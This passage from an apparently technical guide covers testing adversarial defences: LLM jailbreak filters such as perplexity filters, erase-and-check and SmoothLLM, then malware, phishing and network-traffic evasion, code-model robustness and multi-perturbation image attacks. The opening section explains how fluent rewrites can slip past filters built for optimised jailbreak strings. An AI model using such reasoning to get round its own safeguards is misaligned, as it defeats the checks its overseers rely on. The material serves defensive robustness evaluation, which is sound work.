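A tester can often check a filter's assumption before running a full set of attacks. For a perplexity filter, the tester can compare the scores of successful jailbreaks and harmless prompts to see whether the two ranges overlap. The harmless set should include code, unusual names and other languages, since these may also have high perplexity. For erase-and-check, the tester can record whether the safety filter flags the whole prompt and each erased version. If the result never changes, erasing adds nothing for that kind of attack.

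To test SmoothLLM, the tester can take attack prompts that work, damage each one many times at the defence's usual rate, and count how often the damaged copies fail. The tester has to measure this failure rate, α, separately for each prompt, because the same average can lead to very different results. Suppose the damage stops the attack 10% of the time on average. If α is 0.1 for every prompt, a vote over ten copies stops only about 0.16% of attacks. If α is 1 for one prompt in ten and 0 for the rest, the vote stops 10%.

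The full test then needs at least one type of attack that fits the assumption and one that violates it. A filter designed to catch optimised strings needs testing with new optimised strings and with fluent rewrites, all of which must work on the undefended model. The strings test whether the filter works as installed, and the rewrites test whether it protects against other attacks. Harmless requests in both forms show how much of the protection comes from refusing unfamiliar text.

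The tester should report results for strings and rewrites separately, because an average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a filter blocks every string but no rewrites, and the model behind it complies with everything it receives. The attack success rate is then 10% if 90 of 100 test prompts are strings and the rest are rewrites, but 90% if 90 are rewrites.

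## Testing with programs, web pages and malware that must keep working

Someone who alters malware to get past a detector needs the new file to run and still do its damage. An altered phishing page must still persuade its victim to type in a password, and altered network traffic must still follow its protocol or the receiving computer will ignore it. Norms and edit distances are poor limits for such changes because one wrong character can stop a program from running, while renaming every variable alters hundreds of characters without changing what the program does.

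### Changing the features or changing the app

Many malware detectors don't analyse a file directly. Software first converts it into a list of numbers, called features. For an Android app, a feature might be 1 if the app requests a certain permission and 0 if it doesn't. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks that change this list from attacks that change the app itself. If φ is the conversion, z the original app and T the change to it, the altered app has the features

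$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta^*+\eta,$$

where x = φ(z) is the original list and δ* is the change to the list that would best fool the detector. The last term, η, contains the side-effect features, which change only because the app still has to work. In an image, the attacker can set each pixel independently, so there need be no side effects. With software, there is usually no way to turn a chosen list of features back into an app.

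A test on real objects, such as programs or web pages, needs four rules. The tester has to decide which transformations to allow, such as adding code but never deleting it. The tester also has to specify which behaviour must survive and choose tests for it, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. The altered object should look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change also has to withstand preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code before the model runs. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on this last point. The attack only added entries to the file in which an app declares what it needs, so the malware kept working, but a check for unused permissions could have removed those entries.

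### A feature change that no working app can have

Suppose an app secretly sends expensive text messages. A detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in the app and flags it if the total exceeds 0.9.

| Feature | Weight | In the original app? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | +1.0 | Yes |
| Code that sends texts | +0.8 | Yes |
| Map screen | −1.1 | No |
| Permission to read the phone's location | +0.5 | No |

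The app scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = +0.9, so the detector flags it. The best change to the features removes the first two and adds the map screen, for a score of −2.0. But an app with those features can't send texts, so no working version of the malware has them.

The tester might respond by allowing only additions. The best change is then to add the map screen alone, which gives a score of −0.2 and evades the detector. But suppose the map screen crashes without permission to read the location. A working app then needs both the screen and the permission, and it scores +0.3. The detector therefore catches every working version of this malware, even though the feature attack succeeded under both rules.

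Side effects can also help the attacker, as they would here if the location permission had a negative weight. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker usually can't calculate these effects in advance.

Tests on features are still useful because an attack on the real object can exist only if a matching attack on the features exists. If a certificate proves that no allowed feature change fools the detector, no edited app that still works can fool it either, as long as the allowed changes include everything that real edits can produce. Capping the number of changed features may break this condition, because adding one working component can change many features at once. A test with such a cap may miss apps that an attacker could build, and may also count impossible apps as failures.

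### Malware that evades the detector but no longer works

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear malware classifier, and a hardened version of it, using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The researchers added code from harmless apps to malware and evaded both versions, taking a few minutes per app on average. The malware still contained its harmful code, so these evasions show that harmless content can outweigh harmful code in the classifier's score.

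The added code was never meant to run, so the malware should have behaved as before. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of transplant often produces apps that won't build or run properly. They reviewed ten earlier attacks and rated how many apps kept their intended behaviour after each one. The share was low for three attacks, including the one by Pierazzi and colleagues, and high for five others, but they expected those five to be less effective against varied detectors.

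None of the ten studies compared detailed records of what the app did before and after the change. Many checked only that the changed app could be installed or opened. That is weak evidence that the malware still works, because malicious code often runs without showing anything on the screen.

Suppose 90 of 100 altered samples evade a detector, but 60 of those 90 no longer do anything harmful. The reported attack success rate is 90%, but the true rate is 30%. "Harmless" may be the correct label for the 60 broken samples.

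Scano and colleagues checked whether apps altered by their own attack still behaved the same by comparing execution logs and records of API calls (requests to Android's built-in functions) from the original and altered versions. They report high evasion rates against four detectors with few queries. The alterations also cut detections by roughly half on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners. Detectors can therefore still be evaded by apps that pass this stricter check, although matching records show the same behaviour only in the runs that the researchers compared.

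Adversarial training can help here too, but its results need the same scrutiny. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) reports that retraining three detectors with 200 adversarial examples labelled as malicious lowered the attack's success rate by more than 30% on average. The attack changed features, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would handle altered apps that still work.

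### Traffic that could never cross a network

The features of network traffic often depend on one another. If a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet is 500 bytes. An attack that treats these numbers as independent could lower only the average, to 300, but no real connection has those values. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies, covering network and phishing detectors, in which attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced impossible examples. Both studies built the dependencies between features into their search for adversarial examples.

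An attacker may be unable to produce a network connection even if it is possible, because someone who alters live traffic has to choose each change without knowing which packets will come next. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, praise a study by Nasr and co-authors for testing an attacker under this restriction.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks on these systems are still impractical, especially when the model changes over time. It criticises earlier work for altering only the features computed from network traffic, not the traffic itself. A successful feature attack shows that the classifier mislabels some combination of feature values. To show that an intruder could exploit the error, the tester has to send altered traffic through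 a real or simulated network and check that the intrusion still works.

### Code that behaves the same

When the model being tested reads code, the tester can run the original and altered programs and compare their outputs. These tests alter the program itself, whereas the earlier tests of code models altered the task description.

The tester still has to define "the same behaviour". *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair faulty programs, uses eight edits, such as renaming variables, replacing one kind of loop with another and swapping the two sides of a comparison. One edit inserts a line that prints the word "log", which preserves the program's behaviour only if printed text doesn't count as part of it.

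In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions. They rewrote each function by swapping operands or blocks of code, exchanging loop types, or adding code that had no effect. Separately, they replaced the names in each function with common ones from popular Python projects, which were unlikely to suit the function. They ran the altered functions to check that the outputs had stayed the same.

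| Model | Original code | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 57.87% | 66.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% | 61.25% |

Other results from the same study suggest that GPT-5.2 may depend less on variable names than it seems to. Its accuracy was 99% on the original test, but 79.61% when the researchers kept the code and changed only the inputs, and 76.17% when they kept both but asked the model to track types and errors. Almost any departure from the published test lowered its accuracy to between 75% and 80%, which makes the 99% the unusual figure. Memorised answers could produce this pattern, as could an unnoticed difference between the runs.

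The comparison between models is also uncertain because Spiess and colleagues used default settings, which may allow some models more reasoning than others. Gemini 3 Pro's small drop after renaming was not statistically significant. The model evidently doesn't need helpful names to follow a short function, although the test provides little evidence about large programs.

As with word swaps, average accuracy can hide these failures. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write formal statements about how a circuit should behave. Renaming identifiers in the circuit's code raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points but made 19.5% of its previously correct answers wrong. The renaming may have removed misleading clues in some cases and useful ones in others.

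Adding redundant parentheses broke 27.0% of that model's correct answers and 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's. Since this edit kept all the names and their order, the failures can't come from misleading names. They may come from how the code splits into tokens, coding-style patterns the models learned, or something else in the set-up.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites one benchmark on which models generated worse code after changes to names, syntax and formatting, and another study in which models trained to fill in missing code could still do so after renaming and reordering. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that robustness rankings could change when the same model ran inside a different coding agent, so a tester should test the agent that people will use.

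### One hundred phishing pages

In the phishing study mentioned earlier, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector's logs to find out what real attackers do. The detector uses several image classifiers to compare a page's logo, layout and login form with those of legitimate sites. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts.

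Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. They judged that the rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background.

The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. They left the company's name out of 16 pages and used masking on only three. Some pages combined several methods. The researchers found no sign of optimisation, though they accept that they can't prove how the attackers made the pages.

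About one in 46 of the reviewed pages looked adversarial, but that rate can't be applied to all phishing pages because the sample leaves out every page on which the detector was confident. An optimised attack would try to make the detector confident that a phishing page is legitimate, and a page that succeeded would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, so they could have missed tiny changes to the pixels. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple, visible changes, but it does little to rule out other kinds of attack.

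There are other reasons to expect simple methods here. An attacker can't inspect this detector, and to see its verdict they would have to subscribe to the product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. If a cropped logo works, they have little reason to try anything more elaborate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for adversarially robust models, but that claim is too broad to settle with one detector's uncertain cases.

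Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, started from reported phishing pages, so their study was not restricted to uncertain cases. They ran six detectors on 451,514 of these pages and tested a seventh on a sample because it relies on costly Google searches. They then analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Here too, attackers had used simple methods, such as removing a logo or changing its colour.

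Many of one detector's misses came from an outdated list of reference logos rather than from evasion attempts. Adding newer logos raised its detection rate on familiar brands from 74.46% to 87.97%. The tests also needed legitimate pages as a control, because one detector caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 94% of the legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues then altered logos themselves and found that both visible edits and small optimised perturbations could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos. Testing only the methods seen in the wild would have missed the weakness to optimised perturbations, and pixel attacks alone would not have covered the changes that phishers already make.

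The effort an attack takes also affects which tests are realistic, and the number of queries is a poor measure of that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The altered pages had to look like the originals in a browser, a stricter rule than real phishers face. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners used 320 queries, but two people worked on the problem and made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably with a largely automated search.

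A company could look for attacks its detector misses by starting with pages that the detector confidently passed but that victims or other security firms later reported as phishing. Analysts could compare a random sample of these pages with the uncertain cases, and check both the image files and the screenshots for small pixel changes.

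## Combining several perturbation types in one test

Attackers can switch between perturbation types. If blurring a logo no longer works, a phisher can crop it instead. A tester therefore needs to know whether resistance to one type carries over to others, and how to combine results for several types without hiding a weakness to one of them.

A tester can check whether training against perturbation type A helps against type B by using B to attack two models, one trained against A and one trained normally. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports such a comparison on CIFAR10. The normally trained network classified no images correctly under L∞ pixel changes of up to 4/255, and 5.9% under the worst rotation and shift. Training against the pixel changes raised these scores to 71.0% and about 9%. Training against rotation and shift raised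 accuracy on that attack to about 83%, but accuracy under pixel changes stayed at 0%.

Training a model to resist one type of perturbation can also make it worse at resisting another. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with moved digits, a network trained against pixel changes did worse than one without that training.

### A model that must fail one of two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

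$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\!\left(y,\tfrac{1}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad x_i\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,d,\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here 𝒩(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b, and α is a constant. Suppose α = 2 and d = 10,000, so η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost pure noise, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 matches the label 97.7% of the time, as often as the sign of the strong feature does.

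An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label. The sum of the weak features then predicts the correct label only 2.3% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, x₀, which still predicts the correct label about 97% of the time, so a model can resist this attack by relying on x₀.

Suppose the features are arranged in a grid, like pixels, and a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions. If a model relies on the strong feature being in its usual position, the attacker can choose a movement that puts a misleading weak feature there instead. The model could avoid this by ignoring all N positions and adding up the other weak features, but the L∞ attack would then defeat it.

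No other rule does much better. If E∞ and E_move are a model's error rates under the two attacks, then for every model

$$\tfrac12\,(E_\infty+E_{\text{move}})\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. To see why, compare two attacked inputs. One has the label +1, a strong feature near +1, and weak features that the L∞ attacker has tilted towards −1. The other has the label −1, so its weak features tilt towards −1 without any help. The attacker has moved its strong feature in among the weak ones and put a weak feature that happens to be near +1 in its place. The two inputs look almost the same but have opposite labels, so a model that gets one right will usually get the other wrong.

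The theorem assumes that the weak features are independent and interchangeable, that the pixel budget is large enough to reverse all of them, and that movement only relocates the strong feature. It is also about large N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels give N = 49, so 1/√N is about 0.14, and the theorem multiplies this by a constant that may not be small.

The theorem explains how a conflict can arise, but the conflict was smaller on photographs. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR10 network against both pixel changes and movement, it classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks. That was about five points below the 71.0% that a network trained only against pixel changes scored on those changes alone.

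### Choosing comparable budgets

In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one type of change, and ran 32 attacks of five types: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG patterns and elastic warps. Training against strong warps generally raised accuracy on strong warps but lowered it on the other four types. Training against L2 changes carried over better. It gave slightly lower accuracy on L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy on the other four types.

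Such comparisons depend on the range of budgets for each type. The follow-up paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives numbers for the two rules described earlier for setting that range. The range starts at the largest budget that keeps an adversarially trained network within three points of the roughly 87% an ordinary network scored on unaltered images. It ends when the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people.

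A poorly chosen range of perturbation sizes can make robustness seem to transfer between perturbation types better or worse than it does. A network trained against L2 changes seemed well defended against small warps, but tests with larger warps showed that its resistance did not carry over. In the earlier study, Kang and colleagues also deliberately chose lopsided ranges, which made L1 attacks and warps look stronger than they did in the full results.

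Even with a good range of perturbation budgets, testers must still decide how to space the budgets within it. Doubling the budget may make one attack much stronger and another only slightly stronger, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that would hold for any spacing.

### ImageNet-UA and attacks kept out of training

The follow-up paper also introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark meant for models that haven't been trained against its attacks. Designers may train against L∞ or L2 changes, but the test uses L1 changes, warps, JPEG patterns, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). The attacker optimises the weather effects too, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

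For each attack A, the score compares the model M with networks trained against that very attack, over six budgets:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the best accuracy that any network trained against A reached at the same budget. A score of 50 therefore means that the model was half as accurate as the best networks trained against the attack, not that it classified half the images correctly. The table gives the L∞ score and the average over the six held-back attacks. Budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

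| Training | L∞ score | Held-back score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ 16 and L2 4,800 together | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 8 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 6.5 points and lowered the held-back score by 4.7. Someone who tested only L∞ changes would have seen only the improvement. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of training against L2 alone and added only 0.2 points.

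The held-back score is an average, so it can hide a lack of improvement against one attack. L2 training substantially improved resistance to five of the six attacks, but not to fog.

AugMix, which mixes simple random edits into the training images and uses no attacks, also helped. It raised one network's held-back score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved the network's accuracy on unaltered images. L2 training gives a far higher held-back score but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

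### Averages and the share that survive everything

Suppose a tester attacks 100 inputs with type A and, separately, with type B. The model stays right on 80 under A and on 70 under B, so its average score is 75. The number it gets right in both tests could be from 50 to 70. It is 70 if the 20 inputs that fail under A are all among the 30 that fail under B, and 50 if no input fails under both.

In general, let c be accuracy on unaltered inputs, and let s₁ to s_k be robust accuracy under each of k types. The share U that survives every type satisfies

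$$\max\Big(0,\ c-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(c-s_j)\Big)\ \le\ U\ \le\ \min_j s_j .$$

In the example, c was unknown, so the lower limit was based on a value of 100%. If the model gets only 90 unaltered inputs right, A makes it fail on ten of those and B on 20, so it still gets at least 60 right under both. The tester can avoid the estimate by recording which inputs the model gets wrong under each type.

Which figure to use depends on the attacker. An average weighted by how often each type is likely to occur suits a mix of attacks in known proportions. The lowest score matters if the attacker must use one type for all inputs. If they can choose a type for each input, U matters, since it is robust accuracy for a perturbation set that includes every type. Scores by type are still the most useful for finding out what to repair.

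U is usually called "union accuracy", but not all papers use the term the same way. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the L∞ and L2 scores. In the example above, that average would be 75%, although U is at most 70%.

A model's average score across attacks can be much higher than its score on the worst one. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For every attack, they divided a model's accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack and multiplied by 100. The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76, but the highest score any model achieved on its own worst attack was 3.30. Even that model therefore classified at most about 3% of images correctly under its worst attack, while random guessing would get 10% right.

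The two rankings also had different models at the top. The model with the best average score was right on 88.87% of unaltered images, while the model with the best worst-case score was right on 72.47%. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and warps caused the decline.

The worst-case score depends on the strongest setting in the test, so adding one extreme perturbation budget could push it close to zero for every model. The score is also based on the single worst attack for the whole test set rather than the worst attack for each image, so the share of images that survive all 180 attacks could be even lower.

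### Training against several types

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several training algorithms on CIFAR10. The table gives its results for a small convolutional network trained with the standard algorithm, which show how much joint training helps. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
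|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L∞ and L1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

A network trained against both L∞ and L1 perturbations was about five points less accurate under L∞ and one point less accurate under L1 than networks trained against each type alone. But it classified about twice as many inputs correctly under all three types (L∞, L1 and L2) as the best of the single-type networks. It was also almost as robust to L2 perturbations as a network trained against them, although its training included none.

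For the networks trained only against L∞ or only against L1, the share of images that survived all three attack types equals the lowest score on any single type, so every image that survived the hardest type also survived the other two. The network trained against L2 scored at least 25% on each type but only 20.52% on all three together, because some images failed only under L∞ and others only under L1.

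Transfer also depends on the architecture, so a tester can't assume that a pattern found on one kind of network will hold on another. When Yan and colleagues trained a vision transformer against L∞ changes alone, it kept 32.59% accuracy under L1 attacks, four times the convolutional network's accuracy. Adding L1 training raised the share of inputs it classified correctly under all three attack types only from 28.10% to 29.62%.

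When training stops also matters. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues' best jointly trained network correctly classified 20.17% of a sample of 2,000 images under all three attacks at its best point in training, but 7.76% by the end.

In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead train one network against L1 and another against L∞, find a path of intermediate networks between them, and build a model that picks the most suitable parts for each input. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each a little over two percentage points better than the best earlier method they tested. The CIFAR100 model classified 58.34% of unaltered images correctly, but at least one of the three attacks made it fail on more than two thirds of those images.

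These methods need more computation with each added type, so some attack each batch of images with only one type. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes one method that picks the type at random and another that favours the type the model is currently least robust to.

L∞, L2 and L1 all limit pixel changes, and the conflict becomes sharper when colour changes are added. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained CIFAR100 models against two pixel attacks and five colour attacks. The table gives results for one pixel attack and one colour attack, the average over all seven, and the lowest of the seven scores, which is an upper bound on the share of images that survive all seven attacks.

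| Method | L∞ | Colour (ACE) | Average of seven | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| Mean-AT | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% | 13.6% |

TaFD, Xie and colleagues' own method, predicts the type of attack from the pattern of fine and coarse detail in the image, then sends the image to a matching part of the network. It has the best average in this test, but five of the seven attacks change colour, so the average gives colour far more weight than pixel changes. Weighting the two groups equally would raise RAMP's average from 13.3% to about 19%, but TaFD would still lead with about 29%. Xie and colleagues don't report the share of images classified correctly under all seven attacks, which can't be more than 13.6% for TaFD.

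### Changes that mix types

A model can withstand each perturbation type separately and still fail when an attacker uses two on the same input. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with attacks that split the perturbation budget between two types, using, for example, 40% of the allowed rotation and shift and 60% of the allowed pixel change.

| Networks trained against both types | Right under either type | Right under mixtures |
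|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR10, L∞ and movement | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ and movement | 83.8% | 62.6% |

A linear model shows why splitting the budget between two pixel norms adds little. Suppose the full L∞ budget lowers the score by 0.8 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 0.6. Half of each lowers it by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is less than the L∞ attack achieves alone. Combining pixel changes with shifting the image can add more, because a slight shift may already cause most of the harm that a full shift would, which leaves the attacker most of the budget for pixel changes.

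In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) mixed norms differently, choosing for each pixel whether to change it under L1, L2 or L∞ rules. On one defended ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy to 39.36%, compared with 46.96% under the strongest single-norm attack. But each group of pixels got the full budget for its norm, so the total change could exceed any of the separate limits. The comparison also leaves out the share of images that survived all three single-norm attacks. Based on the separate scores, that share could be anywhere from about 18% to 47%, so it's unclear whether mixing did more than trying the three attacks in turn.

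### Holding back types and adapting the attacks

Designers tend to fix the weaknesses they can measure. If they know every type in the test, a good score may only reflect training against those types, as the rising L∞ scores in ImageNet-UA did. The score on a type they have not seen is better evidence of how the model will perform against an attack nobody planned for. Dai and colleagues therefore record which attacks a model's designers could use, and distinguish between full, partial and no knowledge of the test.

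A held-back perturbation type is informative only if it differs enough from the known ones. Holding back L2 from designers who train against L∞ and L1 would be a weak test, since Yan and colleagues' joint training covered L2 with almost no additional training. Warps would be a harder test. In Dai and colleagues' tests, attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist, and the best score on warps was 38.48 out of 100.

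The tester should keep the held-out perturbation type secret until the designers have finished the model, and use it only in the final test. Once the designers have seen the result, they can train against that type, so the next test needs a new one. Anyone can now train against the attacks in ImageNet-UA, so a high score means little unless the designers state that they did not train on them.

Even when the designers don't know which perturbation types will be tested, the attacker should know the defence and adapt the attack to it for each type. A weak search for one type overstates the model's robustness to that type, which also raises the combined score.

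Tramèr and Boneh found that MNIST networks trained against L∞ changes learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few dark pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it. Gradient attacks therefore made the networks look robust to L1 and L2 changes, although gradient-free attacks broke them. Networks trained against all three norms masked their gradients in the same way, and were correct on only about half of the inputs under attack.

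The search also has to be thorough and suited to each perturbation type, as the grid was for rotations. Xie and colleagues ran their two pixel attacks for 100 steps but kept the shorter training settings for the colour attacks, so their colour scores may be too high compared with their pixel scores.

Xie and colleagues also attacked the part of TaFD that guesses the attack type. Some attacks fooled it almost every time, but the model's final answers got no worse. This is only partly reassuring, because the attacker was trying to fool that part and cause wrong answers at the same time, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the first aim weakened the search for errors. A harder test would steer the image to each part of the network in turn, then look only for errors there.

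### A reporting template

A report on a test that combines several perturbation types needs seven items. The right-hand column gives an example of each for an invented model that sorts photographs of household waste into ten kinds. Its designers trained it to resist pixel changes and movement, and the tester reserved patches as a type the model had not been trained on.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
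|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that others could refute | "Of 1,000 test photographs, the model classified 33% correctly on every version our attacks found, across three types of change." |
| Types | Each type, and whether the designers knew of it | Pixel changes and movement (known); patches (held back) |
| Budgets | The limit for each type, with units | L∞ 4/255; rotation up to 15° and shifts up to 5% of the width; one square patch covering 2% of the image |
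| Validity check | Who checked the correct answers, on how many inputs, and how many had changed | Five raters for each of 300 random altered photographs per type; none invalid for pixels or movement, 12 for patches |
| Search effort | The attack, number of tries, access to the model, and signs of a failed search | Full access; AutoAttack for pixels; all 775 combinations on a grid for movement; 500 gradient steps at 20 positions for patches, plus a gradient-free check |
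| Results by type | Scores for each type and for all together, beside an ordinary model | See the next table |
| Types not tested | Plausible changes left out | Colour, warps, printed patches, and mixtures of types |

| | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 92% |
| Pixel changes | 0% | 64% |
| Movement | 21% | 70% |
| Patches (held back) | 38% | 41% |
| Both known types | 0% | 56% |
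| All three types | 0% | 33% |

The trained model's accuracy averages 58% over the three perturbation types, but it falls to 33% when an attacker can choose among them for each photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% is about three points either way. A stronger search could lower the accuracy further.

The training clearly helped against the two known types, but its benefit against patches is doubtful. Suppose 90 photographs survived patches only on the trained model and 60 only on the ordinary one. The paired calculation used earlier for rewritten requests gives a gain of 3 points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 5.4. But the raters found that 4% of the patched photographs no longer had a clear correct answer, usually because the patch hid the object. Those photographs alone could account for a 3-point gain, so the tester should rerun the patch attack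 and accept only patches that leave the object recognisable. If the designers then train against patches, the tester will have to hold back another type, such as warps, to test the next version.
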